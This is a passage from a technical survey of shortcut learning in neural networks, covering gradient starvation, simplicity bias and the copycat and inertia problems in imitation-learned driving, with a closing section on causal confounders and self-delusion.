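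In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network, trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples. They illustrate it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict every move by learning to follow the arrows, so it does not need to learn chess, even though the book contains the information needed to do so.

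A small change in the data can be enough to make a network rely on the easier cue. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a task that normally requires a curved boundary. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network learned an almost straight boundary and ignored the vertical position of the points. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

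Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

loss = Σ ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) Σ f²

Spectral decoupling penalises confident answers, so a network can't keep lowering its loss just by adding weight to the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label in 90% and 80% of images in the two sets of training data, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%. Training on grey images, which have no colour cue, reached 73.0%. They also trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

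The coloured-digit result is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while the colour predicted about 85% in training. Any method that only minimised training error would have used the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test data to choose every method's settings, and they present the experiment as a probe of what the penalty can do. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour, but was less confident in it, so the shape could outweigh it.

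The penalty wouldn't help the two-weight model when the shortcut always agrees with the label. It would shrink both contributions by the same factor, so the shortcut would still supply 16/17 of the output.

### Simplicity bias

A shortcut can also dominate because the rule for using it is simpler. Gradient training tends to find models that use the simplest features, which is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify the examples as well as possible from that feature alone.

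In one dataset, each example had 50 inputs, and a single threshold on the first input was enough to classify every example. Each of the other 49 was just as predictive, but its positive and negative examples alternated in five bands, so using it took four thresholds. After training a network, the researchers replaced some of the inputs with random values and checked how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. Randomizing the simple input reduced the ranking to chance, while randomizing all 49 banded inputs left it perfect. The same happened with 249 banded inputs and one simple one.

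Shah and colleagues then made the simple input less reliable, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each banded input, now with seven bands, still predicted 100%. Fully connected networks of several sizes reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on held-out data, and fell to about 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple input. The same networks reached 100% on held-out data when trained without the simple input. The extra input therefore reduced accuracy even on data like the training data, whereas in the brake-light experiments it did no harm on held-out recordings. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not remove the problem.

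Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their answers, although one network reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Combining several networks or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs did not make them use the photographs.

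Shah and colleagues also prove the effect for networks with one hidden layer, on a dataset with one simple input, one banded input and many noise inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier experiments used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they give a rigorous definition for this type of network. The evidence for deeper networks remains experimental. A dashboard lamp is plausibly a simple feature, since a threshold on the brightness of a few pixels detects it, while pedestrians vary in shape, size and position.

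### Predictivity and availability

The size of the shortcut in the two-weight model and the single threshold in Shah's data both make a feature easier to extract without making it a better guide to the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which covers whatever else makes a model more likely to use it.

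In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The second half contained a hard feature, which needs several layers because it depends on a combination of digits, none of which predicts it alone. The hard feature predicted the label with a fixed reliability of 90%, while the easy feature's reliability varied. When the easy feature's reliability was low, the network used the hard one, but by 80% it relied mainly on the easy one.

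Hermann and Lampinen found that an untrained network can be used to predict which of two features it will favour after training. They fed images of shapes in various colours and textures to networks with random weights, and tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the upper layers. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. Next, they trained networks on images in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. When the two were colour and shape, the trained network represented colour much more clearly. When they were shape and texture, it represented shape more clearly. In some cases the less clearly represented property became harder to read than it had been before training.

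Hermann and colleagues varied availability and predictivity separately. Each example had a core feature with 90% predictivity and a less predictive shortcut, both embedded in a list of 100 numbers. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its part of the list by a constant. They then compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut because the two features together predict better than either alone. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, it influenced deep networks far more than it influenced the best classifier. This bias grew with the number of layers.

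The same thing happened with pictures. A ResNet classified images that contained a circle and a square, whose colours indicated the label. When the circle, which served as the shortcut, took up four times as much of the picture as the square, the network relied on it too much, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the background also influenced the network more than its reliability justified. Removing parts of the background or its colour helped the network recognise birds on the wrong background. This suggests that a camera-based driving model's reliance on a cue can depend on how much of the image the cue occupies as well as how reliable it is.

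### Linear models and deep networks

Linear models were almost unbiased in these experiments, unlike the two-weight model, because the data differ. Hermann's classes overlap, so no linear classifier gets every example right, and exactly one has the lowest loss. With enough training, a linear model reaches that classifier whatever the scale of its inputs. In the two-weight model, many classifiers get every example right, and the scale of the inputs affects which one training reaches and how soon.

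Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network by a model that is linear in a fixed, very large set of features. They show that availability creates no bias in linear networks but does in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance between the classes along it, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ. A shortcut with 85% predictivity would overtake a core feature with 90% once its amplification was about 1.24 times the core feature's. The proof gives only the direction of the bias, which could be tiny because the difference first appears in a ninth derivative.

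The proof also assumes that examples of the same class differ very little from each other. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider this assumption risky for real data and show that it matters. They model the training data as clusters, such as "water bird on water" or "water bird on land", and train a linear network with the squared error. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of a cluster is

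πd / (v + πd²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, d is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose d is 1, and compare a cluster that contains 45% of the examples with one that contains 5%. If v is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, and the common cluster has hardly any advantage. If v is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.048, so the common cluster has about 6.5 times the weight. Linear networks can therefore also favour a shortcut, provided that examples vary and conflict cases are rare.

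Lim and colleagues also correct the explanation that shortcut learning comes from the maximum-margin solution. Spectral decoupling keeps margins small, but they prove that as its penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the squared-error solution, which the common cluster still dominates. They find the same behaviour in a small ReLU network on four clusters of points.

For deep networks their evidence is less direct. They worked out by hand which labels a ResNet had actually learned on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that these labels matched more closely than the true labels with the directions in which the network learns fastest. This fits the theory, but the researchers had selected the labels because the network had learned them.

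### Why a larger network can be worse

Making a network larger can increase its reliance on a shortcut, even though a larger network can represent more complex rules. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, giving rare groups, such as blond men, more weight in the loss. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but their worst-group error rose above 60%, although the larger ones made no errors on the training images. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a model too small to fit all the training data, and 42.4% for models large enough to fit it.

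Sagawa and colleagues explain the preference for shortcuts through memorisation. A large network can fit a training image that breaks its rule by using accidental details found in no other image. If it relies on the shortcut, it has to memorise only the images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, whereas if it relies on a noisy core feature, it has to memorise every image in which that feature is unclear, which may be many more. Memorising more images requires larger weights, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, so it favours the shortcut. A small network can't memorise the images where the shortcut fails, so it has to find a rule that covers them.

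"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that a linear model can do worse on its worst group when it is given added noise inputs, which it can use to memorize training examples. If the shortcut is clear enough and points to the wrong answer in fewer than one in 2,000 examples, a model with enough noise inputs gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Without the noise inputs, a model trained with extra weight on the rare groups can keep this error below one quarter. In simulations, the harm from larger models disappeared when all groups were the same size, and also when the shortcut was noisy enough.

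The analysis also explains why extra weight on the rare groups didn't help the large networks. A linear model that can fit every example approaches the same maximum-margin solution however the examples are weighted, but discarding examples changes that solution. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with weights, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. ALICE, the remedy that reweights an expert's recordings, has the same limit if the network can fit every frame, though Spencer and colleagues designed it for networks that can't.

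### Learned, but given too little weight

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNets on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the original images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

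| Training images in which background matches bird | Original test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds could recognise birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Its earlier layers must have been computing features of the bird, but its last layer, which computes a weighted sum of all the features, gave too much weight to those describing the background.

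The remedy, last-layer retraining, follows from this. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers unchanged and replace the last one with a new layer trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. This amounts to logistic regression on the network's features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results matched or came close to those of methods that retrain the whole network.

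Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is expected. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can lower a regression model's error on test data that resemble the training data.

The Waterbirds networks had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which gave them an advantage. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images like Shah's, with a simple digit above a more complex picture. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. But if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still classify it accurately from the network's features. For cars and trucks, this worked well when the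 digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it agreed in all of them.

These findings are compatible with Shah's because a network can ignore a feature in its answers and still compute it in its earlier layers. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of digits, however, the hard feature could be read from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and even a nonlinear classifier recovered little more. In such cases, a new last layer has no hard feature to reweight, so the earlier layers have to change.

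Retraining the last layer may also leave part of the shortcut in place. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to realistic medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in ImageNet networks, which tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape. On images whose shape and texture point to different objects, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

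## The stopped car that does not start again

Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier, so a network given the car's current motion can predict most commands without using the rest of the scene.

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a camera records 10 frames a second. The driver holds the brake for 299 frames and presses the accelerator in the 300th, when the light turns green. A rule that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 299 of the 300 frames, or 99.7%. In open-loop evaluation, the rule takes that previous action from the recording, so it is right again a tenth of a second later, once the driver has accelerated.

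In closed-loop evaluation, the previous action is the model's own. The model has been braking, so it brakes again, and the car never starts. If the model instead accelerated at random in one frame out of 300, to match the recorded frequency, the car would start after 30 seconds on average, regardless of the colour of the light.

### The inertia problem

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found this failure in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with traffic, pedestrians and weather. Their expert driver was a program with access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. They recorded more than 400 hours of its driving and filtered them down to a 100-hour dataset called CARLA100. The dataset covers one town with 2.9 km of roads, in four kinds of weather.

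The paper also introduces a closed-loop test called NoCrash. The model drives 25 routes on empty roads, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit. Any collision above a fixed severity ends the run as a failure, but running a red light does not. The tests cover the training town and a second, smaller town, under the four kinds of weather used in training and two new ones.

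The model receives one camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the car's speed. It needs the speed because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving, and without that information the model can't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. But while the expert waits at a red light, the car's speed is zero, and in nearly every frame the expert does not accelerate. The model can therefore learn to associate zero speed with not accelerating. The car then stops too often and has trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

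The usual loss functions barely penalize this rule. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to minimize the absolute difference between its commands and the expert's. If such a network used only the speed, its best output for a stopped car would be the median of the expert's commands. In the 30-second wait, those commands are 299 zeros and one press of the accelerator, so the median is zero.

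### Ten hours of data against a hundred

Training on more recordings of the same kind did not fix the problem. Codevilla and colleagues trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, four times each with different random seeds. The models trained on 10 hours did best in most test conditions. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still without using the accelerator for at least eight seconds before time ran out, and the share of failures due to inertia grew with the amount of training data.

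A breakdown of how the runs ended shows where the extra data did harm. Timeouts here include the runs in which the car stopped and never moved again.

| Town and weather | Traffic | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | Empty | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Both familiar | Regular | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
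| New town, familiar weather | Empty | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Both new | Empty | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Both new | Regular | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

With the extra data, timeouts on empty roads, where the car has no traffic to wait for, rose from 4% to 42% when both town and weather were new. In familiar conditions the extra data made little difference or helped slightly. The share of traffic lights that the car crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in the familiar town and weather, but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

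Codevilla and colleagues blame data that grow in volume faster than in variety. Ninety more hours in the same town add many waits at the same lights but no new streets. If the 10-hour set had the same mix of driving as the full one, waiting frames made up the same share of both, so their share alone can't explain the difference. Overfitting to one town would have to explain the rest. That fits the pattern in the table, but nobody isolated it in these tests.

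The result also depends on whether the network is pretrained. The main experiments used a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, success rates were highest with 100 hours of training data, but still lower than those of pretrained networks trained on less data. Inertia failures still increased with the amount of data.

### Predicting speed from the picture

Codevilla and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the network a second task. In their model, CILRS, a ResNet turns the image into a list of features. One branch combines these features with the measured speed and outputs the steering and pedal commands. Another branch predicts the car's speed from the image features alone. To do this well, the ResNet has to pick up visual signs of how fast an expert would be going, such as free space ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light. The control branch uses the same features,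 so it has less need to rely on the measured speed.

In the new town and weather, speed prediction raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In the new town under familiar weather, the gain on empty roads was also much smaller, from 60% to 66%. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that stopped and stayed put, and they do not consider speed prediction a final solution. CILRS still receives the measured speed, so it can learn the shortcut.

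Two CILRS models that differed only in their random seed failed in different ways. One used the accelerator harder and hit other vehicles more often. The other completed more routes but tended to stop when there was no hazard, and timed out more often. Over 12 training runs, the estimated spread in success rate was 4% on empty roads, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. Without ImageNet pretraining, the spread was 23%, 26% and 42%. The improvement from 13% to 24% in dense traffic is well within the spread, so it is weak evidence that speed prediction helps there. The improvement on empty roads is much larger than the spread there.

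### Copying from the past

A model could do without the speed number if it received several consecutive images. These would also show whether the car ahead is slowing down, or that a pedestrian has just disappeared behind a van. But they would still reveal the car's own motion, from which the model could infer the driver's last command.

LeCun, Muller and colleagues recognised this difficulty early, in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. They built a 50 cm off-road truck with two cameras and trained a network to steer it using only the current pair of images. The training data were 95,000 pairs, recorded in the winter of 2003–04 while a person drove the truck by remote control. Steering changes smoothly, so the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well, and successive frames reveal that rate. They expected that a network trained on several frames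 would just continue its current turn, and that the truck would drive in circles. They gave this as a reason for their design but reported no test of it.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem and proposed that it arises under two conditions: the expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the model must be able to infer past actions easily from its observation history. The previous action need not be an input itself. Wen and colleagues regard de Haan and colleagues' experiments, in which it was an input, as a special case. They also treat covariate shift as central to the problem, a position close to Spencer and colleagues' objection.

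Researchers looked for copying in six robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The models received the robot's joint positions but not their velocities, so a single observation left out information that the expert had used. From two consecutive observations, a model could estimate the velocities, but it could also infer the last action.

The test for copying measures how predictable a robot's actions are. Wen and colleagues recorded a trained model's actions as it controlled the robot, then trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine, with no information about the robot's surroundings or posture. They did the same with recordings of the expert. If the model has learned to copy, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. The prediction error for the expert was eight times the error for the cloned model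 on Hopper, and nearly 40 times on Humanoid, a simulated human figure.

More predictable models also earned less reward relative to the expert. Six tasks are too few to show that copying caused the poor scores, but the recordings do show copying. A cloned Walker2d fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never moved from their resting position, like the car at the green light.

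### Removing what only the last action explains

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues split the model into an encoder, which turns the observation history into a list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into the next action. During training, a third network, called the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features. The encoder is trained to make that prediction inaccurate while keeping the information the decoder needs.

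An adversary that predicts the previous action from the encoder's features alone would cause the encoder to remove too much. When a driver brakes in two successive frames, any feature that helps the decoder choose "brake" also reveals the previous action. Wen and colleagues therefore use a target-conditioned adversary, which also receives the correct next action as input. A feature that only indicates the next action then does not help the adversary, so the encoder is not trained to remove it. When the light turns green, however, the previous action is "brake" and the next is "accelerate". A feature that still indicates "brake" helps the adversary, so the encoder learns to suppress it.

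The encoder and decoder together minimise

error(next action) − α · error(adversary's guess of the previous action) + λ · (information in the features)

where α and λ set the weight of each part. The last term is an information bottleneck. It adds noise to the features and charges a price for every bit that passes through, which discourages the encoder from passing on details that the decoder doesn't need.

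The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Adding the second observation helped on five of the six robots, and the remedy then improved on that result on all six. Copying can therefore harm a model even when the history helps overall, and comparing models with and without history would not reveal that harm.

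On Hopper, Wen and colleagues checked what the adversary had removed by having a new network predict the previous action from the next action, with or without a model's features. Its error, in thousandths, was 0.38 with an ordinary clone's features, 5.00 with the next action alone, and 5.97 with features trained against the adversary but without the bottleneck. The adversarially trained features therefore contained almost no extra information about the previous action. The model with these features was about ten times worse than the ordinary clone at predicting the expert on held-out recordings, yet it earned a reward of 683, compared with the clone's 293.

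The adversary needs no new answers from an expert, but DAgger can do better when an expert is available. With 1,000 queries, DAgger scored 2,170 on Walker2d and −15 on Reacher. The adversary also requires engineers to know beforehand that the previous action is the nuisance variable. It worked on short lists of joint positions, but Wen and colleagues say that their improvement on images was not yet significant, and they leave causal confusion in image-based control as an open question.

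### Hiding the car's own trail

Waymo, the self-driving car company, had already used a simpler remedy. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a model on about 60 days of real driving. The model received an overhead drawing of the road, traffic lights and surrounding vehicles instead of camera images. The drawing also included a trail of dots marking the car's own positions over the last eight seconds.

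The dots in the trail of the car's past positions get closer together as the car slows down. In Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), Bansal and colleagues warn that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail already shows the car braking. Such a network would never begin to brake when it drives, because the trail then comes from its own decisions. In half of the training examples, they therefore erased the whole trail except for the current position, so that the network had to find the reason for braking elsewhere in the drawing. This past-motion dropout is meant to stop the network from just extrapolating its past motion. They also deleted segments in which the car stood still for a long time, which reduces the imbalance between waiting and starting.

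Their final model stopped at stop signs in simulation and drove on when the researchers removed only the sign from the drawing. This test changes the cause of stopping directly, and the model responded correctly in all 20 scenarios. The test does not measure the benefit of the dropout, though, because every model in the published comparison used dropout. The simplest of these models also stopped correctly at signs but got stuck behind parked cars in some tests.

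Past-motion dropout assumes that the car's own motion is a separate input. In a video, the earlier frames show both the car's motion and that of other road users, so hiding those frames also removes useful evidence about the others. A network could also learn to use other cues when the past motion is hidden but still extrapolate from it when it is available. In later tests on CARLA, randomly dropping past frames hardly changed the success rate.

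OREO, the object-hiding method from *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, raised success on routes with moving obstacles from 18% to 30%. Ordinary dropout, which ignores object boundaries, reached 26%, and results varied by about five points between runs.

### Giving more weight to the moments of change

In the 30-second wait, only one frame in 300 counts against copying. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned this imbalance into a rough condition for when the copycat problem appears. Let c be the share of frames in which the best copying rule is wrong, with an error of 1 in each and none elsewhere. Let g be the average error, on the same recordings, of the model that would drive best. Behavioural cloning prefers copying if

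g > c

The best driver's error g is not zero, because the recordings contain noise, images are hard to interpret, and a good driver may brake slightly earlier or later than the expert did. In the example, c is 1/300, or 0.33%, so a model that watches the traffic light but misjudges one frame in 100 has a higher loss than one that never starts the car. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not rigorous, since some other model might drive well and have a lower loss than copying.

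Their remedy raises c. They first train a small network to predict each of the expert's actions from earlier actions only. When the network's prediction is far off, the expert has probably reacted to something new, so they call that frame a keyframe. They then give keyframes more weight in the driving model's loss. If the frame in which the light turns green counts 30 times as much as any other frame, the weighted error of the copying rule rises from 0.33% to 30/(299 + 30), or 9.1%, and the model that misjudges one ordinary frame in 100 now has the lower loss.

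Keyframe weighting needs no expert queries and adds little computation to training, but it assumes that a sudden change in the expert's actions marks an important moment. A slip of the foot or a faulty recording would also get a high weight, although Wen and colleagues did not encounter this problem. When they made the weights too large, the model learned ordinary driving so badly that it sometimes failed to stay in its lane.

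More general reweighting methods did not work. Giving rare actions extra weight reduced success in dense traffic from 33.0% to 20.3%. A standard boosting method, which repeatedly adds weight to the examples the current model gets wrong, reduced it to 3.0%.

### Predicting the change in action

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that the expert's command in CARLA100 was almost identical to the previous one in 68.8% of frames. Their remedy changes what the network has to learn from the past.

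The network has two streams. A memory stream receives the whole history and learns to predict the difference between the next action and the previous one. A policy stream receives the current image and the memory stream's features, and predicts the next action. During training, the policy stream's errors do not update the memory stream, which could otherwise learn to pass on the previous action.

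If the driver keeps braking, the difference is zero. If the driver keeps accelerating steadily, it is also zero. Repeating the last action therefore gives the memory stream no way to predict the frames in which something changes. Chuang and colleagues justify the design with an inequality. Let m be the memory features, aₜ the next action, aₜ₋₁ the previous one and rₜ their difference. Then

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m)

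The left side is the information that the memory m adds about the next action once the previous action is known. H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. The first term on the right depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound only by reducing the second term, which means predicting the change better from the memory. The inequality holds because knowing the previous action as well as m can't increase the uncertainty about the change. Chuang and colleagues point out that the memory may still keep some information about the previous action.

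The next table compares success rates in dense traffic on NoCrash. The history is the current image and six earlier ones. The first two columns of results come from the 2021 keyframe paper, first with the car's speed as an input and then without it. The last column comes from the 2022 paper, also without the speed.

| Method | 2021, speed given | 2021, no speed | 2022, no speed |
|---|---|---|---|
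| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% | 13.1% |
| History | 33.0% | 25.7% | 34.1% |
| History, past frames dropped at random | 34.0% | 25.3% | 35.6% |
| History, target-conditioned adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| History, keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% | 41.9% |
| History, residual prediction | not tested | not tested | 52.0% |
| History, DAgger | 35.2% | 28.3% | 42.7% |

When the model was given the speed, adding the history made it worse, and keyframe weighting only brought it back to the level of a single-image model. Wen and colleagues suggest that the speed already supplies most of the information the history could add in this test. Without the speed, the single-image model almost always failed, and the history became valuable. A single-image model therefore depends heavily on the same input that Codevilla and colleagues had identified as the source of the inertia problem. Speed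 is part of a vehicle's ego status, which also strongly affects planners' scores in tests on recorded data.

The adversarial method gained at most a few points and did worse than the plain history model in 2022, which supports its inventors' doubts about using it on images. DAgger did worse than keyframe weighting in 2021, even with 120,000 expert queries, and about as well in 2022 with 150,000. In the 2021 test where the models were given the car's speed, DAgger drove faster than the keyframe model (18.5 against 14.9 km/h) but had more collisions (60 against 43).

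Residual prediction gave the best result, and in the new town it raised success in dense traffic from 15.3% with plain history to 25.7%. But part of the gain seems to come from the two-stream design rather than from predicting the change in action. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory stream to predict the previous action itself, which they had wanted to exclude, success was still 47.0%, with a spread of about five points between training runs. Letting the policy stream's errors change the memory stream gave 45.0%. The current image was also essential, since a controller that used only the memory features failed every run.

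Chuang and colleagues tested for copying more directly by altering the image history. They selected recorded frames in which the car was moving and the model's output kept it moving, then replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. The road ahead was clear, so a good driver in a stationary car would have set off. The model with plain history stopped in 40.9% of these cases, the keyframe model in 23.0% and the residual model in 16.2%.

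Even the best of these models still stopped for no visible reason in about one case in six. Wen and colleagues repeated the predictability test on their own models and found that the keyframe model repeated itself less than the model with plain history, but still more than the expert. With the speed given, the error in predicting the next action from past ones (lower means more repetition) was 1.60 hundredths for the expert, 1.19 for the keyframe model and 0.97 for the model with plain history. In 2026 it was still unclear how much of the past a model controlling a robot arm can safely receive.

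## The tail light the learner cannot see: missing inputs and hidden causes

A model can also fail because it lacks an input that the expert used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above. The footage shows each car's position and speed, which a model could use to learn how hard to accelerate. But the drivers also watched the tail lights of the car ahead, which the drones did not record.

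The tail light is a confounder because it influences both the driver's action and how well that action turns out. Unlike the confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, it is missing from the recordings.

Zhang and colleagues show how this harms a clone in a toy version where every quantity is 0 or 1. Z stands for the positions and speeds, L for the tail light and X for the driver's action. The light is on half the time, whatever the value of Z. The right action is 1 if Z and L are equal and 0 if they differ, and it earns a reward of 1. The driver sees both Z and L and always earns 1. For either value of Z, the driver chooses each action half the time, so a perfect clone that sees only Z acts at random and earns 0.5 on average. No other rule based on Z does better, because Z carries no information about the light.

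### When imitation can still match the expert

Zhang and colleagues also give a test for whether imitation can work despite a missing input. It starts from a causal graph that includes the action X and the outcome Y:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves X. Any path that still connects X and Y now runs through something other than the effects of the action.
2. Look for a set of the learner's inputs that blocks all these paths. Knowing a common cause blocks a path through it. A path through a common effect is blocked already, and knowing that effect opens it.
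3. If such a set exists, clone the expert using exactly those inputs.

They prove that if no such set exists, the recordings and the graph together cannot guarantee a match with the expert's performance.

In the highway graph, the path X ← L → Y remains after the first step. Only L could block it, and the learner cannot observe L, so the test fails. Suppose instead that the light still influences the driver but does not affect the outcome, perhaps because the driver brakes for it out of habit and only the distance to the next car matters. The graph then has no arrow from L to Y, so the path is gone and Z is a sufficient input. For each value of Z, the clone brakes as often as the driver, though at different moments, and gets the same results on average.

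Adding an input that looks like a substitute for the missing one can make imitation worse. In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car on the left as a possible input. Both the tail light and the weather influenced that braking. The weather also affected the outcome, and the learner could not observe it. The light had no direct effect on the outcome in this version. A clone that used only the speed of the car in front almost reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes, at a distance of 0.0018, while a clone that also used the left car's braking was off by 0.2937. The (second) clone's actions varied with the weather, unlike the expert's.

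Failing the test rules out a general guarantee, but imitation can still work in some individual cases. If the recordings also measure an intermediate effect of the action, the actual probabilities can sometimes be used to find a policy that matches the expert. In one of the paper's examples, the expert averages 0.82, and so does a policy that always chooses 0.

### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

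A tail light changes from moment to moment, but other hidden causes, such as ice on the road, last for a whole drive. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model with a long observation history can go wrong when it infers such a cause from the drive so far.

In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on many such rounds learns that the chosen box always contains the prize, which is true when the expert chooses. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. The probability that the prize is inside is one half, but the model predicts a probability of one because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data.

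Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. When the expert acts, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

When the model acts, its action is an intervention, and the middle factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues call using the wrong formula "self-delusion". It does not arise if the model can observe θ or determine it from its other inputs.

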